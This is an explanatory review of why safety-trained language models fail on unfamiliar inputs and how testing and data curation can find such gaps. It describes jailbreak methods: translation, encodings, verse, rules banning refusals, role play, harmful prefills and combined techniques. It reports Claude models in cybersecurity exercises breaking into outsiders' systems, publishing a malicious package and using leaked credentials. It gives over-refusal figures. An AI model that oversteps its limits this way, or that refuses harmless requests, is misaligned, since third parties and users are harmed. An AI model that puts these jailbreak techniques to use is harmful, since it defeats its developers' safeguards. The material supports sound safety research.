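# Out-of-distribution failures of aligned language models and how data curation can reduce them

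## What an out-of-distribution failure is and how models are trained for safety

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train these models to follow instructions and to refuse requests that could cause harm. Researchers call a model aligned if it behaves as its developer intends. An out-of-distribution failure happens when an aligned model misbehaves on an input unlike its training examples.

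In some models, translating a harmful request is enough to produce such a failure. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on 200 harmful requests. The model answered none of them in English. When the requests were translated, using a benchmark that spans 60 languages, it gave unsafe answers 13.7% of the time. The model could evidently read the other languages well enough to help, but its refusals had not fully carried over to them.

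### The stages of training

The Allen Institute has published the data and intermediate versions of its Olmo models, so outsiders can see each step of their training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web text, academic papers and other documents. Two shorter stages follow, one weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and the other towards long documents. For one 32-billion-parameter version, these three stages took about 47 of the 56 days of training. They produce a base model, which can continue almost any kind of text but does not reliably refuse harmful requests.

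Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually in several steps:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. A safety example here is typically a harmful request with a refusal as its answer, or a harmless request that looks harmful with a helpful answer.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with a frozen copy of the model from the previous step as the point of comparison. A safety pair might prefer a refusal to a harmful answer.
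- Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model write its own answers or carry out tasks. A program, another model or a human scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent.

Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave as intended. Developers do it at different stages. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) uses an open recipe adapted from an earlier Olmo model. The adapted recipe's SFT mixture includes three public collections of safety data, and the original recipe's RL stages add none. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also does safety training during RL. Its September 2026 report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, describes tasks that Anthropic altered so that a legitimate obstacle makes them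 impossible. The model earns a reward only if it accepts failure and does not try to get around the obstacle.

Later training stages can strengthen or weaken the safety behavior a model learned in earlier ones, even when safety is not their main purpose. On the Olmo team's safety tests, where a higher score is better, the 32B Instruct model scored 92.1 after SFT, 88.9 after DPO and 89.5 after RL. The version trained to reason at length before answering scored 64.8 after SFT, 68.8 after RL and 83.6 after a longer RL run. A model can also learn safety behavior before post-training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) added safety material to the final stretch of one branch of a pretraining run. That branch's refusals differed from those of the other branches even after identical SFT and DPO.

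### Out of which distribution?

A training stage's distribution is the range of topics, languages, formats and situations in its inputs, and how often each kind occurs. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a stage if it is unlike that stage's examples in a way that can change the model's behaviour. Whether an input is OOD therefore depends on the stage it is compared with, and for safety the useful comparison is usually with the safety training.

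An input may be common in pretraining data but absent from safety data. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) found that the leading models of the time could read requests written in a standard text encoding and would answer harmful ones. They reasoned that the models had learned the encoding in pretraining, while safety training probably contained nothing so unnatural. They called this mismatched generalization and proposed it as one of two failure modes, along with competing objectives. Developers of commercial models seldom publish their safety data, so outsiders can only infer whether an input is OOD for these models.

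Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided the guesswork by training their own guard models, which are separate classifiers that label a prompt or conversation as safe or unsafe. They kept seven kinds of misbehaviour out of the training set. They concede that a base model's pretraining data may have included some of these, but argue that models learn which behaviour is acceptable mostly in post-training, so leaving the examples out at that stage simulates misbehaviour that nobody foresaw. The guard models often failed on the excluded kinds, which supports using post-training as the reference point.

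Unfamiliar inputs need not be dangerous. The same benchmark includes harmless conversations in Swahili, which are OOD for its training set. Unfamiliar harmful requests don't always succeed, either. Llama 3.3 70B, another model that Neuwinger and colleagues tested, gave unsafe answers to 13.0% of the English requests and only 5.3% of the translated ones. A coverage gap, or blind spot, is a narrower term than OOD. It means a region of possible inputs that the model can handle but in which its safety training does not reliably take effect.

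Where those gaps lie depends on the particular model as well as on its data. The general reason is that infinitely many functions fit the same training examples and diverge elsewhere, as the UK AI Security Institute explains in *Learning Theory*, part of its research agenda. Chang and colleagues measured the effect in small models from 25 pretraining corpora, with three pretraining runs per corpus that differed only in random seed. They gave every model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order, and recorded how often each of the 150 resulting models failed to refuse each of about 3,200 adversarial prompts. Two models from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for separate runs on the same corpus, only slightly higher than the 0.779 for runs on different corpora.

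The choice of corpus mattered more for how often a model failed, accounting for roughly half the variation between models, though with a wide margin of error. These models had at most a billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. Still, the result suggests that a list of a model's training examples can help testers decide where to look for gaps, but can't replace testing the model.

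Researchers can also compare inputs by the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. They can record these activations and search them for patterns, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents them as a combination of a few features.

### Wording, harm and situation

People use "out-of-distribution" for at least three kinds of novelty, and training data that covers one may do nothing for another.

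Unfamiliar wording changes a request's form but not its meaning. Most jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse, rely on it. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite 1,200 harmful prose requests as verse and gave both versions to 25 models. On average, 8% of answers were unsafe for the prose and 43% for the verse. The effect varied too much between models to be called "universal". Unsafe answers rose from 10% to 72% for DeepSeek's models but only from 2% to 5% for Anthropic's, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 became slightly safer. The averages also describe only one style of verse, because a single model rewrote all the requests using one set of instructions.

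A model may fail to recognise an unfamiliar kind of harm even when the request uses ordinary language. For example, it may refuse requests involving well-known extremist groups but miss a local movement or a slur that only one community uses. To separate this problem from the effect of translation, Neuwinger and colleagues replaced the harmful terms in each request with placeholders, translated the remaining text and filled the gaps in the target language. In a further set, they inserted people, groups or events specific to the culture, sometimes rewording the text around them. These localized requests succeeded less often than the translated ones on Olmo (11.9% against 13.7%) but more often on the smaller of two Apertus models (12.2% against 10.1%). They also exposed failures that the translated requests had missed. Translating an English safety set would therefore leave part of the problem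 unsolved, because the translated examples would still refer mostly to English-language harms.

In an unfamiliar situation, the model is doing something different from what it did in training. Much safety data consists of user requests that an assistant answers or refuses, but an agent that runs commands, calls other software and reads the results can do harm even when nobody makes a harmful request. Feng and colleagues give an example of training data misleading a guard model. In their training set, every call to an outside tool succeeds and the conversation is labeled "safe". In the test, a call fails and the assistant tells the user that it worked. The guard model labels this conversation safe too, apparently because tool calls had always been safe in training. The user's wording isn't suspicious, so a jailbreak filter would find nothing.

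### Failures without an attacker

In 2026 several such failures affected real systems. Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents, involving four Claude models and seven test runs. The models were attempting cybersecurity exercises in which they had to retrieve hidden data from a target machine. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they broke into systems belonging to outsiders. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. The exercises called for hacking, but nobody was trying to trick the models into attacking outsiders.

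Anthropic now identifies two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way permits the task to continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. In its first report, in July, Anthropic had leaned towards the view that the models simply believed what their instructions told them. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, without checking, that the company was part of the exercise.

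Anthropic attributes the biased reasoning only partly to gaps in training coverage. It found no single root cause, but concluded that leaving a few safety tasks out of the final training of Mythos 5, including impossible tasks of the kind described above, "likely did contribute" to that model's unusually poor behaviour. In a follow-up experiment, a version trained on a broader set of such tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, against 4.1 for the released model. This is decent evidence that broader training reduces the behaviour, but it is harder to say how much the lack of it explains the incidents.

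Anthropic also suggests that its models may lean towards assuming they are in a simulation when they are unsure, because many of their training tasks take place in simulations. But milder forms of biased reasoning also appeared during training, so the behaviour was not confined to unfamiliar situations. The company is more definite that it had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

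The problem can also occur without a configuration error. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines tests in which UK AISI had deliberately enabled internet access. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

### Attack success rate and over-refusal

Suppose a tester sends a model ten requests. Five are harmful, and five are harmless but resemble the harmful ones. The model gives a harmful answer to one of the harmful requests and refuses two of the harmless ones.

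Attack success rate = harmful answers ÷ harmful requests = 1/5 = 20%

Over-refusal rate = refusals of harmless requests ÷ harmless requests = 2/5 = 40%

A model that refuses all ten requests has an attack success rate of 0%, but it is useless because its over-refusal rate is 100%. A model that complies with all ten has the opposite scores. A model can score 0% on either measure by doing badly on the other, so a claim of improved safety needs to report both.

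The trade-off appears in real models. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B gave unsafe answers to fewer than 1% of harmful requests, whether in English or in translation. It also refused 32% of the harmless requests in one set and 45% in another, while Olmo refused about 5% and 6%. GPT-OSS looks far better on attack success alone, but a user with a harmless question might well prefer Olmo. The over-refusal figures are probably somewhat too high for both models, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

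Attack success rates from different studies are often not comparable. Bisconti and colleagues collected one answer per prompt, while Chang and colleagues collected 20. If a model gives a harmful answer to a request once in 20 tries, the success rate is 5% of attempts but 100% of requests, counting a request as successful if any attempt worked. The rate per request is closer to what a persistent attacker cares about. Studies also define success differently. Chang and colleagues counted any coherent answer that was not a refusal, whereas Wei and colleagues had a separate category for replies that neither refused nor addressed the harmful request.

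## Why safety training leaves gaps

A prominent explanation comes from Wei and colleagues, who tested jailbreaks on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 in 2023. They attributed the failures to mismatched generalization, in which a model has capabilities that its safety training doesn't cover, and to competing objectives, in which training to be helpful can conflict with training to refuse. Later researchers have also attributed failures to the form of the training data and the way models learn from it.

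### Mismatched generalization and competing objectives

The best evidence for mismatched generalization in the 2023 tests comes from comparing a weaker model with a stronger one. Wei and colleagues sent 32 harmful requests in a standard text encoding to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 3% and unclear replies to 91%, apparently because it could not read the encoding. GPT-4 could read it and gave harmful answers to 34%, so the extra capability had opened a gap in safety. They expected larger models to have more such gaps, because every new skill creates inputs that safety training has to cover.

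Competing objectives arise because a chat model has learned to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or producing an improbable continuation. One attack told the model to open its answer with an agreeable phrase, which a refusal rarely follows in ordinary text. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of the 32 requests, but only 6% when the phrase was a neutral greeting. Another attack set rules that excluded the usual wording of refusals. It worked on 25% of the requests, and on none when the rules were reversed. These are differences of only five and eight answers, but they suggest that the content of the instruction mattered.

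Broader training data addresses mismatched generalisation more directly than it addresses competing objectives. If a safety set contains no encoded requests, a developer can add some. When objectives compete, the model may already have seen many refusals of the same request, but the rest of its training still rewards it for following instructions. Wei and colleagues traced this problem to the training objective, which typically penalises a model for moving too far from its pretrained behaviour. They concluded that more data and larger models would not solve it.

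Data can still change how a model resolves a particular kind of conflict. The role-play attack that worked best on GPT-4, with a 75% success rate, never worked on Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role play. But Claude also refused a harmless request with the same framing, and at least one other attack worked for each of the 32 harmful requests.

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) adds a further cause, lack of robustness. A safety training set may include examples of a kind of harm, but too few for the model to keep refusing when the prompt changes slightly. The paper classifies known attacks and does not test this explanation by experiment. If the explanation is correct, a list of the topics in a safety training set will overstate its coverage, because some of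 those topics may have too few examples.

### The argument from smaller support

Could a developer avoid gaps altogether with enough data? Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Intrinsic Ethical Vulnerability of Aligned Large Language Models*, offer a mathematical argument that gaps are inherent in safety training that follows pretraining. It concerns the support of a distribution, meaning the set of inputs to which the distribution gives a probability above zero:

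supp(D_align) ⊆ X_align ⊊ supp(D_pre)

Here D_align is the distribution of the safety training data, D_pre is the distribution of the pretraining data, and X_align is the region of inputs that share the safety data's format and style. The symbol ⊊ means that X_align covers only part of the pretraining support. This is hard to dispute, because pretraining sets are far larger and safety examples usually follow a fixed conversational format.

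Lian and colleagues then argue that safety training has no effect outside X_align. They write the probability that the trained model gives answer y to input x as

- P_align(y|x) = P_pre(y|x) · exp[A(x,y) − γD(x,y)] / Z(x), if x is in X_align
- P_align(y|x) = P_pre(y|x) · exp[−γD(x,y)], otherwise

P_pre is the pretrained model's probability, A favours safe answers, D penalises departures from pretrained behaviour, γ sets the strength of that penalty, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Outside X_align, the term A disappears, so the model behaves roughly as it would have before safety training.

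That conclusion does not follow from the difference in support. A model uses the same parameters for every input, so training on one input can change its answers to others. For a small training step of size η on the safety loss L, the change for an input x′ that was not in the data is approximately

Δ log P(y|x′) ≈ −η ∇L · ∇log P(y|x′)

where ∇ denotes the gradient, the direction in parameter space in which a quantity rises fastest. The change is zero only if the two gradients are at right angles, and an input's absence from the training data does not make them so. The proof gets its result by setting the safety gradient to zero for every input outside X_align. In effect, it assumes that safety training does not generalize beyond that region.

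The results in the same paper are evidence against such a strong assumption. Lian and colleagues describe earlier attacks as attempts to find prompts outside the aligned distribution. They list 14 of these attacks, none of which succeeded on more than 20% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B. Meta, the model's developer, may have trained it on similar attacks, but its tendency to refuse probably carried over to some unfamiliar prompts.

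The argument still works under the weaker assumption that, for some inputs outside the safety data, a model's ability to answer generalizes but its refusal behavior does not. This is plausible, but only testing can show whether it is true of a given model, because even models with identical safety training can fail on different prompts.

Lian and colleagues do have evidence that such inputs exist. Their attack, which moves a request out of the usual conversational format, succeeded on all 300 harmful requests against 19 of 23 models, and on between 79% and 99% of them against the other four. The 19 perfect results are weaker evidence than they look, because nine of those models had already given harmful answers to more than half of the requests when asked plainly, and one of the nine had no safety training. The attack also tries variant after variant until one works. Llama 3.1 8B provides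 stronger evidence, since its rate of harmful answers rose from under 2% for plain requests to 100% under the attack. The attack is easiest to use on models that attackers run themselves, because a hosted chat service normally adds the conversational format.

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) gives a more optimistic theoretical result for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which human judgements of answers supply the reward. If the training data meet a certain coverage condition, the learned model's shortfall from the best achievable one shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, so four times as much data would halve the shortfall. But guarantees of this type usually apply to new inputs from the same distribution as the training data, so this one probably offers little assurance about unfamiliar inputs.

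### Shallow alignment

Gaps can also occur partway through an answer. A model generates each token based on the prompt and everything it has written so far, so its input can include a half-finished harmful answer. Safety data seldom contain such inputs.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins, and called this shallow safety alignment. The paper compared the safety-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models at each token of a set of harmful answers. It used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities for the next token and grows as they differ. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards.

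A short refusal phrase at the start of an answer made even base models look fairly safe. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests, but when Qi and colleagues forced its answers to open with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its measured benefit by teaching only the opening. They also started safety-trained models' answers with harmful text, and attack success rose from near zero to over 50% as that text grew longer.

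Ordinary training data do little to teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write example answers do not begin a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely has one to penalise.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model trained on refusals learns mostly from their first tokens. Once a refusal has begun, the base model can already predict much of the rest. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss for a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, and the gradient with respect to that token's score has size 1 − p. If the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.1 and a later word 0.99, the gradient is 0.9 for the first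 word and 0.01 for the later one.

Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for both SFT and DPO, assuming that the base model is almost certain of every later token. In the two Llama models they measured, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5. The model still learns something from later tokens, so the proof describes a tendency more than a limit. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues argue instead, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, that the training signal weakens at later positions because those tokens depend on a longer context. Both explanations predict the same fall in divergence, so we can't use that fall to tell which is right.

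As a remedy, Qi and colleagues proposed adding recovery examples, in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Lyu and colleagues tested how well this generalizes. They gave Llama 2 7B Chat one of three kinds of further training, then placed 25 to 100 tokens of harmful text either at the start of an answer or inside a refusal. The attacks generally succeeded more often when the harmful text was longer.

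| Further training | Attack success, harmful text at the start | Attack success, harmful text inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75–84% | 77–86% |
| Recovery from a harmful opening | 4–21% | 18–34% |
| Recovery from harmful text placed inside a refusal | 7–21% | 3–6% |

Training models to recover from harmful openings helped against both attacks, but less when the harmful text came later. For the training in the last row, Lyu and colleagues tried 32 random positions in each refusal and chose the one from which the model was most likely to continue harmfully. This training largely closed the remaining gap. Training on ordinary refusals gave almost no protection, so the kind of example clearly mattered in this case.

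The size of the benefit may depend on the model. In tests by Bach and colleagues, recovery examples cut the success rate of harmful openings on Llama 2 7B Chat from 23.0% to 0.8%. Their own method discourages tokens that the base model favours more strongly than the safety-trained model does. It did about as well on Llama 2, at 0.5%, but on Qwen 2.5 7B it only lowered the rate from 85.9% to 44.3%. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and results on it may overstate how well a remedy works.

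Some safety training is also less shallow than others. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a staged version. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between positions 20 and 100 of an answer. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current models as shallow, but accepts that the safety decision comes early. It trains the model to write an explicit assessment and a decision before answering, so that safety no longer depends on a brief refusal phrase.

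### Repetitive refusals

Refusals in safety data tend to sound alike, which may teach a model to link a stock phrase with superficial features of the prompt. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured repetition in three public safety sets, using entropy among other measures. Entropy is H = −Σ p(w) log p(w), where p(w) is the share of the text made up by token w, and it is low when a few tokens dominate. It was 9.18 for the answers in the most repetitive set and 12.05 for general instruction data. If the logarithm is base 2, as is usual, these values are equivalent to drawing evenly from about 580 and 4,200 tokens. The other two safety sets scored 10.05 and 11.11, so repetition varies a good deal between safety sets.

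Fine-tuning computes its loss only on the answers, so a training set with very varied harmful prompts can still train the model to give nearly the same refusal each time. Liu and colleagues argue that the model memorises this stock refusal and applies it too readily, which they regard as a form of overfitting.

To test this, they trained 1-billion-parameter Llama models on mixtures with different shares of safety data. With no safety data, the models refused 63% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The refusal rate rose to 84% with 40% safety data and to 97% with only safety data. The rate without safety data is already very high, so the increase is more informative than the rates themselves.

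The experiment does not isolate the effect of repetition, though, because a larger share of safety data also means more refusals and fewer ordinary answers, either of which could raise over-refusal. A cleaner test would keep the number of refusals fixed and vary only their wording. The study also measured refusals of harmless prompts, not jailbreaks, so it is only an inference that a model that refuses in response to superficial cues might well miss harmful requests that lack them.

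### Defences that hold singly

A safety training set might cover several attack techniques but not their combinations. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) studied this in GPT-OSS-20B, which had refused nearly all the harmful requests from Neuwinger and colleagues. Shida, Imai and Kansa wrote ten prompts for each of seven kinds of harm and combined three known techniques: changing the answer's layout, giving the model a role, and adding a side task.

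The layout technique alone succeeded 14.3% of the time, and all three techniques together succeeded 71.4% of the time. Pairs of techniques succeeded between 28.6% and 71.4% of the time, and layout with the side task matched all three together.

These figures are less precise than you would expect from 70 prompts. They equal one-seventh and five-sevenths, and the study lists them beside the number of harm categories in which the attack succeeded. If each category counts as one observation, the 95% confidence intervals run from under 1% to 58% for the single technique and from 29% to 96% for the combination. The study also gives no separate result for the role or the side task, so it does not show that the model resisted each technique on its own.

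Shida and colleagues suggest that the combined tasks overload the model's safety reasoning, but they did not measure this. Another possible explanation is that the prompts were unlike anything in the safety training.

The 2023 tests allow a cleaner comparison, although they used older models. Wei and colleagues separately tested three techniques on GPT-4: asking for an agreeable opening, banning refusal wording and encoding the request. These succeeded 22%, 25% and 34% of the time, respectively. Combining them raised the rate to 56%, and adding further techniques raised it to 94%. Covering every combination with training examples becomes impractical, since ten techniques can form 1,013 combinations of two or more. Developers therefore need training on some combinations to carry over to others.

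### Wrong goal or missing examples

The forum post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* argues that models learn the wrong thing from safety training. Inner misalignment means that a model trained on the right behaviour learns an unintended goal that happens to produce the same behaviour on the training examples.

The post focuses on flagrantly harmful requests, such as those for instructions for making a nerve agent. No one rewards a model for answering these, companies have strong reasons to prevent it, and models have read enough to recognise the harm. Yet translating a request or putting it in the past tense has been enough to get an answer. The post concludes that models learned narrow cues for refusing instead of the simple rule against helping people cause serious harm. It presents this as evidence against the hope that capable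 models will easily absorb human values from training text that is full of them.

Commenters on the post objected that a jailbreak may shift the model into a different persona, leaving the values of its usual assistant persona intact. The author replied that what matters is whether the whole system is safe. Other jailbreaks work by deceiving the model. An assistant that believes a false story and acts reasonably on it has poor judgement, but not necessarily bad values. The author also considers whether jailbreaks show only a lack of robustness to adversarial inputs, but argues that this fits poorly with models that seem to know the rule and break it anyway.

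It therefore matters whether a model represents harm internally while it complies with a harmful request. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports some evidence that it can. The study inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into partly written answers, then used linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, to detect harmful content. The longer a harmful answer had run, the more clearly the probes detected harm from the activations at the inserted tokens. The signal was much weaker at the answer's own tokens. But a probe can detect information that has no influence on what the model writes next, so these results don't show that the model is breaking a rule it has learned.

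The two explanations, missing examples and narrow cues, overlap because a model can learn a narrow cue when no training example contradicts it. But they predict different results from adding examples. A developer could test this by training a model on several kinds of jailbreak, perhaps with the reasons for refusing, and testing it on a kind left out of training. If the model had mostly lacked examples, it should resist the new kind too, while still answering harmless requests that look similar. If it keeps learning narrow cues, each added kind of jailbreak will fix only failures of that kind. The model's activations could also help explain a failure. A strong signal of harm in the activations would suggest that the model recognised the harm but did not act on it, while a weak signal would suggest that it never recognised the harm.

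The evidence is mixed. Claude v1.3 resisted the best role-play attack but not others, as the narrow-cue reading predicts. But Lyu and colleagues found that training Llama 2 7B Chat to recover from inserted text also protected it against four other kinds of attack. The success rate of one, which appends an optimised string to the request, fell from 34.5% to 2.5%. However, they compared the result only with the original model, not with one given the same amount of further training on ordinary refusals. It is therefore unclear whether the recovery examples taught a broader rule or the extra refusal training caused the improvement.

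## Finding the gaps by testing

To find out where a model's refusals fail, a developer has to send it harmful requests in many forms and record the answers. A grid keeps the testing systematic, with a row for each kind of harm, a column for each way of presenting a request, and the attack success rate for each combination in its cell. The work has six steps: choose a set of harmful requests, decide how to vary the inputs, write inputs for every cell, sample several answers to each, judge the answers, and rank the cells that fail.

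### Fixing the requests

Every column should use the same underlying requests, because otherwise a difference between columns could come from the requests. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, chose 24 requests for each of 11 hazards, 264 in all. They sent these to eight open-weight models, first as written and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The models gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of the plain requests and 18.65% of the rewritten ones. Maple and colleagues call the difference, 7.57 percentage points, the resilience gap.

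Leaving out the plain version is a common mistake, because without it a tester can't tell whether the model never learned to refuse a request or learned to refuse it only in its usual form. The plain version can also expose odd results. Three of the five larger models in the benchmark gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one. They may have been robust, but they may also have misunderstood the rewritten prompts or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. Rewriting some harmless requests in the same way would help distinguish these explanations.

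Requests from public benchmarks can leak into training data, in which case a refusal may show only that the model has seen the question before. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, suspected this of GPT-4o, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 72B. All three refused all 100 benchmark requests, and even with 100 attempts per request, they answered only two or three. Three other models answered 40 to 70 under the same conditions. Better safety training could produce the same pattern, so this is only weak evidence of leakage.

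A tester who has the training data can check directly whether test prompts overlap with it. Chang and colleagues dropped a test prompt if more than half of its tokens fell in eight-token sequences that it shared with a single training prompt. Together with a check for exact matches, this removed 194 of about 6,500 prompts. They removed another 46 because a prompt with the same jailbreak template had already failed the check. This kind of filter would still miss a leaked request that someone had translated or thoroughly reworded.

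A tester without access to the training data can write new prompts and compare a model's results on them with its results on public ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, did this for ten guard models. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of 145 new ones, while another guard model's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. Leakage of the public prompts into the training data may not explain the whole drop, because many of the new prompts presented harmful requests as business or research tasks and may have been harder.

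### Choosing the dimensions

Maple and colleagues treat the type of harm and the attack technique as separate dimensions, so a tester can combine any technique with any harm. Other useful dimensions are language, writing style, format, surrounding context, number of conversation turns, tool use and where the text appears in the input. Peláez-González and colleagues point out that a chat model's input contains a system prompt and the model's own earlier output as well as the user's messages. A test grid that varies only the user's messages will miss failures that begin partway through an answer.

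Testers can easily end up testing only the dimensions that are simple to automate. The MLCommons benchmark covers single text prompts but not long conversations or tool use, so it could not have revealed the failures in Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises.

The opposite problem is a grid too large to fill. Eleven harms, ten languages, five styles and three conversation lengths make 1,650 cells. With 24 requests per cell and ten answers per request, the tester would have to judge 396,000 answers. Varying one dimension at a time leaves fewer answers to judge, but it can miss failures that appear only in certain combinations.

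### Language, alone and in combination

Research on low-resource languages, which have little text online, shows how much the combination of language and jailbreak can matter. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) sent 200 harmful requests to six models in ten languages, both plainly and with two jailbreaks. The table gives the share of unsafe answers in English and Telugu for the plain requests and for one of the jailbreaks, which sets rules against refusing.

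| Model | English, plain | Telugu, plain | English, jailbreak | Telugu, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0% | 4.0% | 15.0% | 38.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5% | 49.5% | 47.5% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 50.0% | 94.5% | 60.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.0% | 35.5% | 99.5% | 71.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.5% | 47.5% | 99.0% | 58.0% |

On plain requests, the four open models were much less safe in Telugu than in English, while the two commercial models were not. Atil and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks reverse the usual pattern, making high-resource languages more vulnerable than low-resource ones. With this jailbreak, that was true of the three smaller open models but not of the largest one or the two commercial models. GPT-4o failed most often in Bengali with the same jailbreak, at 82.0%. Testing Bengali only with plain requests (8.0%)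 and the jailbreak only in English (15.0%) would have missed this failure.

A low rate of unsafe answers in a low-resource language may also mean that the model did not understand the requests. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that GPT-4o Mini's unsafe rate rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba. Aya 101 seemed 35 points safer in Yoruba than in English, but it scored only 0.28 for comprehension in Yoruba. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), most of the Somali answers from three of the four models were too unclear to count as either refusal or compliance. If testers mark such answers as safe, a safety gap may appear later, when a new version of the model understands the language better. Refusals, harmful answers and incoherent answers therefore need separate labels.

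Poor translation can hide failures in the same way. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested seven commercial models in English and four African languages. Translating a single request now mostly fails as a jailbreak. Only DeepSeek's model had a success rate above 10% in any language, whereas an earlier study measured 83% for a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 in Kiswahili. Multi-turn conversations still worked, with success rates of 53% to 84% in English and 42% to 71% in Kiswahili, although these conversations came from a collection of successful jailbreaks. Rates for isiXhosa and isiZulu were lower, and many of the replies were nonsensical.

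Native speakers then corrected the opening messages and continued the conversations themselves. Success rose from 46% to 58% in isiXhosa and from 49% to 62% in isiZulu. Marx and Dunaiski attribute the increases to better translations, but success also rose in English, which needed no translation, from 73% to 88%. At least part of the improvement probably came from people adapting to the model's replies, which a fixed script can't do.

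*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) looked for the cause inside the models by measuring their internal refusal signal in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For most combinations of language and model, harmful prompts produced less than 10% of the signal they produced in English. This broadly held for both literal translations and culturally adapted versions. The result fits the idea that refusal fails to carry over to these languages even when meaning does, but a weak refusal signal doesn't show that a model would give a harmful answer.

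### Where test inputs come from

Testers can fill the cells with hand-made transformations, prompts from real use, ordinary rephrasings, or the results of an automated search, but each source tends to miss something.

Hand-made transformations change the form of a request in a known way, which makes a failure easy to interpret, but they can test only the kinds of change that someone has thought of. Even crude changes can expose gaps. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) made 25 randomly altered copies of each request, for example with mistyped characters. This raised attack success by up to about 11 to 21 points on safety-trained models from the Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 families. Some of the increase may come from the extra attempts, since the unaltered request got only one.

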